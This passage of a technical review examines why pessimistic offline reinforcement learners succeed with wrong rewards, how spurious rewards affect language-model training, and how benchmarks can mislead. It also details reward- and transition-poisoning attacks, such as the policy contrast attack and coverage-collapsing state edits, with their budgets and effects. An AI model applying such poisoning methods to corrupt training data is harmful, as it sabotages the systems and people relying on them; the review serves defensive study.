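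These conditions do not reliably predict when offline RL will do better. The Meta-World recordings of Li and colleagues were mostly noisy and up to 500 steps long, but behaviour cloning still beat offline RL trained with the true reward on many tasks. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on similar tasks had found the same. Their own results add another condition that favours offline RL. When bad recordings stop early, planning can help even if the rewards are useless.

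Li and colleagues used plain behaviour cloning as their imitation baseline, which copies short and long recordings alike. They did not test copying only the full-length recordings. In the lurching example, those recordings contain no lurches, so copying them would also produce a robot that stays up. This method would use the same information about episode length without any pessimism. It would have less data, because only about one recording in seven runs to full length, whereas a pessimistic learner can also use the good parts of the short ones. The hopper results therefore show an advantage over ordinary copying but not over every kind of imitation.

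### Survival bonuses

An online learner can also learn to survive from a reward that contains no information about the task. If every step gives a positive reward and anything after the episode ends counts as zero, the learner gets more total reward by making the episode last longer.

Researchers encountered this problem in adversarial imitation learning. This method trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell an expert's steps from the learner's, and rewards the learner for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. A common reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, where $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is always positive.

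Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of the reward's sign alone in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They fixed $D$ at one half, so that every step earned the same reward of about 0.69, and used no expert demonstrations. An online learner still reached a return of about 1,000 on the hopper task, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behaviour cloning achieved. A hopper that stands still for a full episode earns about the same. By contrast, ATAC with wrong rewards on hopper-medium gets more than 90% of the expert's score. The robot in the hopper-medium data moves forward, so a policy that stays close to the data hops as well as staying upright.

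A positive reward does harm when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator then gives $D = 1/2$ for the step from 1 to 2, $D = 2/3$ for the step to the goal, and zero for the step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and natural logarithms, the expert's route is worth

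$$0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$

while the detour is worth

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

The learner gets more reward for moving in a loop than for imitating the expert. In a simulation where a robot arm had to reach or push a block, this kind of reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. An alternative reward, $\log D(s,a)$, has the opposite bias. It is always negative, so it encourages the learner to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both biases by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of assuming that this reward is zero.

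Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tasks in *DERAIL* to detect the bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of a standard adversarial method matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second, while a third had the reverse problem. Freire and colleagues warn that the bias can be a major confounder when episodes vary in length, as they do for the hopper and walker2d.

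Only some of the wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used contain a survival bonus. The table compares what such a bonus alone would encourage with what ATAC learned.

| Data and reward | Reward per step | Behaviour the reward encourages | ATAC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, random | 0.5 on average | Staying up | Stays up |
| hopper-medium, zero | 0 | None in particular | Stays up |
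| hopper-medium, negated | Mostly negative | Falling at once | Stays up |
| peg insertion, random | 0.5 on average | Delaying success | Succeeds in 83% of trials |
| peg insertion, negated | Between 0 and 1 | Delaying success | Succeeds in 92% of trials |

Good results with random rewards on the hopper are therefore weak evidence for the survival instinct, because an ordinary survival bonus would also produce them. The negated reward is a much stronger test there. In Meta-World, where success ends the episode, both random and negated rewards discourage completing the task, much as the positive reward did for Kostrikov and colleagues' robot arm.

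Pessimism can outweigh these incentives. With rewards scaled between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a hopper that receives −1 at every step has a value of −100. That is lower than the zero an online learner assigns after a fall, but higher than the −200 that ATAC can assign to states missing from the data. This comparison depends on the falls having been removed from the hopper data.

### Random rewards in language models

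A more recent result with language models sounds similar. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random instead of using a program to check them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse. On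 AIME 2025, a competition newer than Qwen's training data, the substitutes for correct rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Random-reward gains in language models differ from the survival instinct when all rewards are zero. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if all answers get zero, the model does not change. But ATAC still learns to hop when trained with zero rewards.

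Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). The usual limit is 1.2 times the old probability, which a token that already has a probability of 0.85 can never reach, but a rarer token can. Random updates would then strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, and its answers with code tend to be more accurate. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with wrong rewards.

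In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) object that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained the same model, and that accuracy often rose without clipping. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In one run without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although training later became unstable.

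Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the recall of memorized answers to a group of middle layers in Qwen. They could strengthen or weaken this recall by scaling the activity of certain neurons in those layers.

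Memorization cannot explain everything, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on synthetic problems. They compared two versions of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more selected data had begun. Both were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9, though individual runs varied widely. What the models had learned beforehand evidently affected how much they gained. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, leaves open whether clipping, memorization or model strength explains such gains.

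Mao and colleagues' language models improved from a fixed set of stored answers, so a fixed dataset doesn't reliably distinguish offline RL methods such as ATAC from language model training, even though language models usually write new answers throughout training. A firmer difference is where the useful behaviour comes from. The hopper policy learns to hop entirely from the recordings, and pessimistic value estimates keep it close to them. The language model already has mathematical skills from earlier training, and GRPO has no value function that could assign low values to missing answers. Changing the starting model can therefore remove the gain from random rewards even when the training questions stay the same. For the hopper, changing the dataset can have that effect, as the medium-replay results show.

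## What it means for reward poisoning

Reward poisoning means deliberately altering the rewards in a training dataset to change the learned policy. For instance, a company that buys recordings to train a robot may not know who assigned the rewards. If a pessimistic learner can do well on some datasets even when every reward is wrong, an attacker can do little harm by changing the rewards in those datasets.

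### The limit on reward-only attacks

The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker changes only the rewards, so the recorded states and actions stay as they were.
2. The learner is pessimistic enough for the altered rewards.
3. Its policy therefore stays almost entirely within the data.
4. The harm is therefore at most the gap in true return between the best and the worst in-support policy.

If $\Pi_\mu$ is the set of in-support policies and the data cover the optimal policy, then

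$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_\mu} V_r^{\pi} - \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\mu} V_r^{\pi} + \text{a small error}.$$

This bound does not depend on how many rewards are altered, so an attacker who rewrites every reward faces the same limit as one who rewrites a few.

An attacker who falsifies rewards has more influence over an online learner than over an offline one. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) points out that false rewards can steer an online learner towards poor states, so that it never observes how a good policy behaves. An offline learner's dataset contains the good behaviour whatever the attacker does to the rewards.

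Some online problems are hard to attack too. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study attacks that push an online learner towards a target policy, in problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The amount of tampering needed depends on whether changing the rewards of other actions can make the target policy's action the best by a fixed margin in every state that policy visits. If it can, the attacker changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target, which happens ever more rarely, so the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it can't, the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm without defences. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the environment, much as it depends on the dataset in offline learning.

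### Where the argument can fail

Whether an attacker can change only the rewards depends on who supplies them. Xu and colleagues consider a reward-only attack realistic because rewards often come from human users, while the agent itself determines the states. That fits an annotator who scores finished recordings, but not a supplier of the recordings, who could change the states too. An attacker could also exploit how episodes end. Li and colleagues removed falls from the hopper data, and anyone who could restore them would let the robot stay within the data by falling.

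The required amount of pessimism depends on the altered rewards. The theory of Li and colleagues assumes reward labels between −1 and 1. In their experiments, the floor on ATAC's value estimates drops when the lowest label drops, but unusually high labels don't change it. A series of very high labels could therefore outweigh the penalty for leaving the data, unless the learner rejects labels outside the expected range. Li and colleagues also used the true score to choose the level of pessimism, and the victim of an attack doesn't have that score.

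Staying within the data helps the learner only if the data have a positive bias. Negating every reward did not lower ATAC's score on hopper-medium, but it lowered the score by 53% on the more varied hopper-medium-replay.

In theory, no reward can do more harm than the negated one. But a real algorithm trained on negated rewards may not find the worst in-support policy, so another wrong reward can do more harm in practice. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, ATAC scored 47.4 with true rewards, 40.3 with negated rewards and 31.1 with random ones. Testing only with negated rewards can therefore underestimate the damage from reward poisoning.

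### Algorithms designed to withstand corruption

Other researchers design algorithms for an attacker who alters a limited part of the data. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker inspect the dataset and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the transitions with anything. They study tasks of $H$ steps whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features. They prove that in the worst case every algorithm loses an amount of order $dH\epsilon$, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

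The loss is unavoidable because the attacker can target one rarely recorded action. In a problem with 100 state-action pairs, at least one pair makes up no more than 1% of the data. An attacker who alters 1% of the transitions can replace every reward recorded for that pair, so the learner cannot tell whether the action is excellent or worthless. This does not contradict Li and colleagues' result, because a worst-case problem need not have positively biased data.

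The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues estimates values with a regression method that tolerates some corrupted data. When the data cover only some policies, it also subtracts a penalty that grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so it needs $\epsilon$ or a close upper bound as an input. They prove that every algorithm needs this information when coverage is partial.

Their proof uses a choice between two actions. Suppose 10% of the records concern action A, with an average reward of 1, and the rest concern action B, with an average of 0.5. If the data is clean, A is better. But A's true reward may be 0, and an attacker may have changed all its recorded rewards to 1. A learner that succeeds on clean data has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 if the data is poisoned. The survival instinct doesn't help, because both actions are in the data.

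Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend this work to nonlinear models of value. They define the corruption level $\zeta$ as the total distortion that the attacker's changes cause in the Bellman updates over the dataset. With $n$ episodes, their bound on the loss has one term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and another proportional to $\zeta/n$. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data, $\zeta$ grows with $n$, so the second term never vanishes. Their algorithm gives less weight to a data point if the rest of the data contain little information about it, because a false value does the most damage there. Their theory requires the learner to know $\zeta$, but in their experiments they tune the corresponding setting instead.

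| | Zhang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may alter | Everything in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the transitions | Rewards and next states, up to a total of $\zeta$ | Every reward, but nothing else |
| What the possible harm depends on | $\epsilon$ | $\zeta/n$ | Gap between in-support policies |
| What the learner must know about the attack | $\epsilon$, if coverage is partial | $\zeta$ | The range of the labels |
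| What the data must provide | Coverage of a good policy | Coverage of a good policy | Positive bias as well as coverage |

The robust algorithms' guarantees can be very weak for long tasks. With partial coverage, the corruption term in Zhang and colleagues' bound is at least about $H^2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, ignoring constants. A task of 1,000 steps with rewards of at most 1 has a maximum return of 1,000, and the bound is below that only if the attacker alters less than about one transition in a million.

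### An attack that works within the data

Xu and colleagues also assume that a pessimistic learner stays with policies the data support, and they use this assumption to design an attack. Their attacker sees the whole dataset but does not know which algorithm the victim will use and cannot observe training. The attacker may change only rewards, by at most $B$ for any single reward and at most $C$ summed over all of them. They assume the victim's algorithm finds a policy whose return, according to the rewards in the dataset, is within $\delta$ of the best in-support policy's.

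This assumption makes the result of an attack predictable. By the paper's Theorem 4.4, if the attacker replaces the true reward with another function $\hat R$, the victim learns an in-support policy that is within $\delta$ of the best under $\hat R$. That policy's true return is at most the highest true return among such policies. The budgets the attacker needs follow directly from the differences between the old and new rewards.

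Theorem 4.5 gives conditions for an attack to push the victim's true return below a chosen level $V$. An in-support policy is good if its true return is at least $V$, and bad otherwise. The attack is certain to succeed if, under the altered rewards, some bad policy beats every good one by more than $\delta$. It can succeed only if some bad policy falls no more than $\delta$ short of every good one. For $\delta = 0$ the two conditions are the same. If a bad policy truly earns 20, a good one earns 100, and $\delta$ is 5, guaranteeing success with this bad policy requires altered rewards that raise its return relative to the good one's by more than 85. The bad policy must also beat every other good one by more than 5.

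Negating all rewards reverses the ranking of every policy, which is more than the theorem requires. The attacker only has to make one bad policy rank above the good ones, so a smaller budget may be enough. But the data must support such a policy. If every in-support policy earns at least $V$, no change to the rewards, including full negation, can reduce the victim's return below $V$.

The policy contrast attack of Xu and colleagues makes good policies supported by the data look bad and a poor policy look good. They compared it with three other attacks under the same budgets. Random inversion flips the sign of 30% of the rewards, chosen at random. The other two, random policy promotion and random policy inversion, come from online learning and target arbitrary policies, whether or not the data support them. The table also includes full inversion, which exceeds the budget. TD3+BC is an offline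 algorithm that adds a behaviour-cloning term to an online algorithm.

| Dataset and algorithm | No attack | Full inversion | Policy contrast | Random inversion | Random policy promotion | Random policy inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
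| halfcheetah-medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 |

Among the attacks with limited budgets, policy contrast does the most damage in four of the six cases. Random inversion lowers the victim's score by at most a little over six points in every case except hopper-medium-replay. The damage can depend heavily on which rewards the attacker changes. On walker2d-medium-replay, random inversion lowers IQL's score by 1.5 points, while policy contrast lowers it by 48 with the same budget.

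The results don't show that one attack is best on every dataset. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, random policy promotion reduces IQL's score almost to zero, while policy contrast lowers it by only 6.5 points. On hopper-medium-replay, two of the simpler attacks reduce the average score more than policy contrast does, though the results vary considerably between runs.

Policy contrast causes its largest losses, 60% and 64%, on the medium-replay data for walker2d and hopper. In the other four cases, the losses are between 11% and 22%. This fits the idea that an attack can do more damage when the data are varied, but Xu and colleagues used only one algorithm per dataset in this comparison, so the algorithm may also explain part of the difference. In all six cases, the attacked agent still scores higher than behaviour cloning did in the experiments of Li and colleagues, so a victim would probably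 have gained nothing by ignoring the rewards and copying the data.

Fully inverting the rewards lowers the victim's score by more than 80% in five of the six cases. These low scores may reflect how bad the worst in-support policy is, rather than a lack of pessimism in ordinary algorithms. Xu and colleagues changed only the rewards, so the hopper and walker2d data presumably still contained the falls. A robot that falls early would then remain within the data and score better under the inverted rewards.

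Halfcheetah allows a cleaner comparison because its data contain no falls. With true rewards, IQL scores about the same on the medium-replay data in both papers, 44.3 and 43.7. With negated rewards, it scores 1.1 in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 18.1 in Li and colleagues'. The two groups used different code, and Li and colleagues chose their settings using the true score. Someone who runs a standard implementation may get much less protection than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Xu and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, the algorithms with the strongest theoretical support for a survival instinct.

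In a further test on hopper-medium-expert, policy contrast lowered the scores of all four algorithms that Xu and colleagues tried. AWAC, which imitates recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage, was the most robust. Allowing more total change to the rewards made the attack stronger. Halving the largest permitted change to a single reward also made it slightly more effective, so screening a dataset for extreme rewards is not a sufficient defence.

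### Testing a defence

A good score on hopper-medium with random or inverted rewards is weak evidence that a new defence works, because ATAC does well there without any special protection against poisoning. A better test would use data on which a standard pessimistic algorithm fails under the same attack, so that a good score can't be explained by the data alone.

The kind of attack also matters. Ye and colleagues compared their robust algorithm, UWMSG, with SAC-N, which is pessimistic because it uses the lowest of many value estimates. On halfcheetah with random changes to the rewards, both reached a return of about 7,300. With changes that Ye and colleagues call adversarial, UWMSG reached about 1,020 and SAC-N about −56. The random test alone would have shown no benefit from the defence. The total amount of corruption may have differed between the two tests, so the attack's direction may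 not explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues regard even these earlier tests as random attacks, because the tests flip the rewards of randomly chosen records. A defence that passes them may still fail against an attacker who chooses which rewards to change. Xu and colleagues report scores for full inversion alongside those for their own attack, which gives readers one baseline for how an algorithm scores when trained on wrong rewards. The main comparison by Ye and colleagues has no such baseline.

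### Attacks on the recorded transitions

An attacker who can change which transitions the dataset contains can remove the protection. In the grid world, cutting the good recordings short at the key made PEVI prefer a useless loop even though the rewards were correct, so checking the rewards would not reveal such an attack.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attack coverage by altering recorded states and actions. They find short sequences of behaviour that are rare in the data and change them slightly to resemble common ones. They altered 1% of the data and mostly limited each change to 5% of the original values. Across three simulated robots and a driving task, the average return fell by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker could also use features from an agent trained on the clean data.

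Even when the attacker saw only 1% of the walker2d data, the attack cut CQL's return by 70%, from 3,132 to 952. A standard anomaly detector did no better than chance at telling altered data from clean data.

Behaviour cloning lost about as much as the other algorithms, so ignoring the rewards does not defend against this attack. On the hopper, its return dropped from 3,450 to 384. The loss is surprisingly large, given that 99% of the examples the cloned policy copies were unchanged, and an independent replication would be valuable.

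Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of coverage. They extend the coverage coefficient from single actions to sequences and show that it can grow exponentially with sequence length. This growth raises an upper bound on the error, but the error itself need not grow. Their coefficient also excludes sequences that are missing from the data, so completely erasing a rare sequence from the data would not increase it.

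Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that missing coverage is only part of the cause, because deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them. They point out that altering the sequences also changes the distribution of common behaviour. They measured returns, not how often the policies left the data, so it is unclear whether the attack breaks the survival instinct or leads the agent to a bad policy within the altered data.

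Some defences cover altered transitions. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds noise during training and computes a guaranteed minimum expected return that depends on the size of the attack. For the same guaranteed return, the method tolerates about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. Since a trajectory has about 1,000 transitions, the guarantee for trajectories can cover far more altered transitions if they are concentrated in a few trajectories. The noise also lowers performance on clean data. On halfcheetah, the average return fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5 at the lowest noise level and 83.4 at the highest.

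## What it means for offline reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers compare offline RL algorithms by the scores their policies reach on D4RL and similar collections. On data with a strong positive bias, a pessimistic algorithm can get much of its score without the recorded rewards, so a higher score may not mean, as researchers usually assume, that the algorithm makes better use of those rewards. Li and colleagues warn that this gives some algorithms a hidden advantage, and that unless one controls for the bias, it is hard to distinguish an algorithm's ability to maximize returns from its survival instinct. ATAC, for instance, scores lower on hopper-medium with true rewards than with zero rewards, so its ordinary score there is poor evidence that it maximizes returns well.

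### The first evidence

The problem emerged in research on learning rewards from human judgements. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) tested on which D4RL datasets a learned reward could make any difference. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and retrained existing offline algorithms. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives results for four of them: advantage-weighted regression (AWR), BCQ, BEAR and CQL. AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. BCQ and BEAR restrict the policy to actions that resemble the recorded ones.

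The table gives raw returns averaged over three seeds. The last column appears to be the return of a random policy, since it is the same for every algorithm. So Shin and colleagues do not seem to have trained on random rewards, and they did not test negated rewards.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, AWR | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
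| halfcheetah-medium, AWR | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay, CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 | −286 |
| halfcheetah-expert, AWR | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| halfcheetah-expert, BEAR | 11,329 | 11,269 | 10,628 | −286 |
| maze2d-medium, AWR | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On halfcheetah-medium, AWR loses less than 5% of its return without the true rewards. It loses far more on Maze2D, where a ball has to reach a fixed goal in a maze. In the Maze2D data, the ball travels between randomly chosen places, so only the reward identifies the right destination. Shin and colleagues conclude that the reward matters when the data are highly varied or come from many tasks.

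They also conclude that expert data make the reward unnecessary. BEAR's results support this, but AWR's don't. With the true reward, AWR's return on halfcheetah-expert is only about 4% of BEAR's. AWR's returns are similar with and without the reward because training failed in both cases. Unless the returns are high, their similarity isn't evidence that an algorithm can learn without the reward.

The two algorithms also differ on halfcheetah-medium-replay, where CQL does about a third better than AWR with the true reward. With zero rewards, CQL's return is negative, while AWR's hardly changes because of how AWR weights each recorded action. The weight is $\exp((R - V(s))/\beta)$, where $R$ is the return that followed the action and $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR is exactly behaviour cloning.

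A constant nonzero reward can still carry information when episodes differ in length. Suppose two recordings continue from the same state, one for 100 steps and the other for 500. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, their returns are 100 and 500, so AWR favours the actions in the longer one. Shin and colleagues point out that episode endings can leak information about the task this way. Their results fit this explanation. AWR does better with the average reward than with zero on all five hopper datasets, but on only three of the five halfcheetah datasets, where episodes are equally long. The average reward on the hopper therefore works partly as a survival bonus, and a reward of zero is a cleaner test because it removes that bonus.

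To choose datasets for later experiments, Shin and colleagues computed a degradation percentage,

$$100 \times \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\, 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the returns from the zero reward, the average reward and the random policy. The result is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86%, for maze2d-medium and zero for hopper-medium. With a threshold of 20%, they kept two mazes, a traffic-merging task, halfcheetah-random and one simulated kitchen task.

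The degradation percentage depends heavily on its definition. The 2021 version divides by the size of $J_{\text{true}}$, while the later paper uses a different divisor. On halfcheetah-random, the true reward gives a return of 11.0 and the best substitute gives −48.3, which is a degradation of 539% under the earlier definition and 20% under the later one. The percentage also depends on the algorithm. Shin and colleagues selected datasets by AWR's results, but on halfcheetah-medium-replay the degradation is 5% with AWR and 80% with CQL.

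Shin and colleagues attributed the effect to offline algorithms keeping their actions close to the recorded ones, so expert data lead to expert behaviour whatever the reward. This does not explain how a learner can do much better than the policy that produced its data. Li and colleagues explained that case by the survival instinct and positive data bias, and also tested rewards that actively mislead the learner.

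### Why learned rewards are hard to evaluate

The problem is most serious in preference-based learning, where nobody writes down a reward. A person compares pairs of short recorded segments, and a model learns a reward $\hat r$ that accounts for the choices. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$ with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma^0)}},$$

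where $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the sum of the learned rewards over the segment. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on $\hat r$, and researchers judge the learned reward by how well that policy does on the true task. If a zero reward would have produced an equally good policy, the score doesn't measure the quality of the learned reward.

Shin and colleagues rescaled AWR's scores so that a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. The table gives the scores for their zero and average rewards on the same scale. In the last column, the learner asked for the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most.

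| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | Learned from random comparisons | Learned from chosen comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 83 | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 95 | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| maze2d-umaze | 10 | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| maze2d-medium | −11 | −16 | 72 | 86 |

A constant reward scores 104 on hopper-medium, so a score of 94 with a learned reward doesn't show that reward learning worked. The same score on maze2d-umaze is evidence that it did, because constant rewards score very low there. Choosing the comparisons well also adds about 15 points on the mazes but makes little difference on the other two datasets.

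### Datasets built to need the reward

Most work on offline preference-based learning nevertheless used D4RL, so Choi and colleagues collected new datasets. For the main ones, called medium-replay, they trained an online algorithm on the true reward with three seeds and kept all its experience until it succeeded about half the time. They checked progress only every 50,000 steps, so the final success rate ranged from 32% to 78%. The data range from unskilled early attempts to competent behaviour.

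Each of their medium-expert datasets combines 50 expert trajectories for the task, 50 with different object and goal positions, 100 from an expert at a different task, 200 from a random policy, and 200 from a policy that takes expert and random actions equally often. Choi and colleagues also added noise to every policy. Only a twelfth of the trajectories come from an expert doing the intended task with the original object and goal positions.

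They then trained IQL on every dataset with the three wrong rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| hammer (medium-expert) | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

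No wrong reward gives a success rate above 26% on any of the Meta-World datasets. The separation between true and wrong rewards is also clear, though less complete, on the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite. A two-legged walker reaches a return of 840 with the true reward, 234 with random rewards, 190 with zero rewards and 29 with negated rewards.

The drawer task shows how much results depend on the data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL opened the drawer in 84% of trials with zero rewards and 52% with negated rewards. On Choi and colleagues' recordings, the rates were 26% and 0%. Li and colleagues had recorded a scripted controller and marked each success as a final state. Choi and colleagues used a learner's varied experience and do not mention marking successes this way. The two groups' code and settings also differed, but the comparison suggests that readers can tell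 little from a benchmark's name about whether the reward matters.

IQL with zero rewards is close to behaviour cloning, so its failure shows that copying these data doesn't work, but not that a more pessimistic algorithm would fail. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* adopts the datasets because they are "not learnable with incorrect rewards", but the IQL runs can't establish that. The paper's own algorithm, APPO, trains a critic to make the policy look worse than the recorded actions, much as ATAC does, so it might have a strong survival instinct. The paper's main results don't include a run with wrong rewards.

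With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeds in 81% of dial-turn trials and 64% of trials at pressing a button behind a wall, and beats IQL with the true reward on both tasks. Choi and colleagues' method also beats IQL with the true reward on the button task, succeeding in 79% of trials. It trains its policies with IQL, which succeeds in only 2% of trials when the rewards are zero, so the learned reward must account for nearly all of that success. The same is probably true of APPO, but confirming it would require a zero-reward run. APPO succeeds in 27% of trials on the sweep task, where IQL with a simple reward model reaches 87%, which suggests that pessimism alone doesn't solve every task in these data.

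Methods rank differently on the new datasets. Choi and colleagues report that existing preference-based methods rarely beat the simplest reward model there. DPPO, which learns a policy directly from the comparisons, beats it on only one of the eight medium-replay tasks with 500 comparisons, by 0.8% to 0.1%. On D4RL's hopper-medium-expert, DPPO scores 108.1 with unaltered human labels, the highest of the methods compared in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025). The tasks differ in more than their bias, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but DPPO's high D4RL score didn't predict success on the new datasets.

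### Noisy labels tested on D4RL

Rajaram and colleagues study the effect of mistakes in people's comparisons. They flipped 10, 20 or 40% of the labels in existing preference datasets, learned rewards from the altered labels and trained IQL on D4RL data. They also measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one across the recorded steps. The table shows the results on walker2d-medium-expert for the Preference Transformer, a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula.

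| Labels flipped | Correlation with the true reward | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

The correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.11 while the score stays the same. Even a reward that correlates negatively with the true one gives a score of 93.7, compared with 107.6 for the true reward. The obvious explanation is that the score depends mostly on the data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL scored 106.2 on an edited version of this dataset with every reward set to zero.

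A learned reward may be useful even if it correlates only weakly with the true reward, since the same can be true of a shaped reward. Training on the same dataset with every reward set to zero would show how much of the score is available without the learned reward.

On hopper-medium-expert with no flipped labels, the Preference Transformer's reward has a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward, yet the policy trained on it scores 89.6, compared with 80.8 for the true reward. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that good Bradley–Terry rewards can outperform the true reward when the data contain much expert behaviour. The scores have standard deviations of 28 and 45 across eight seeds, so the gap between them may be due to chance. The high score with an almost uncorrelated reward still needs an explanation, and positive data bias is at least as plausible as the one they suggest.

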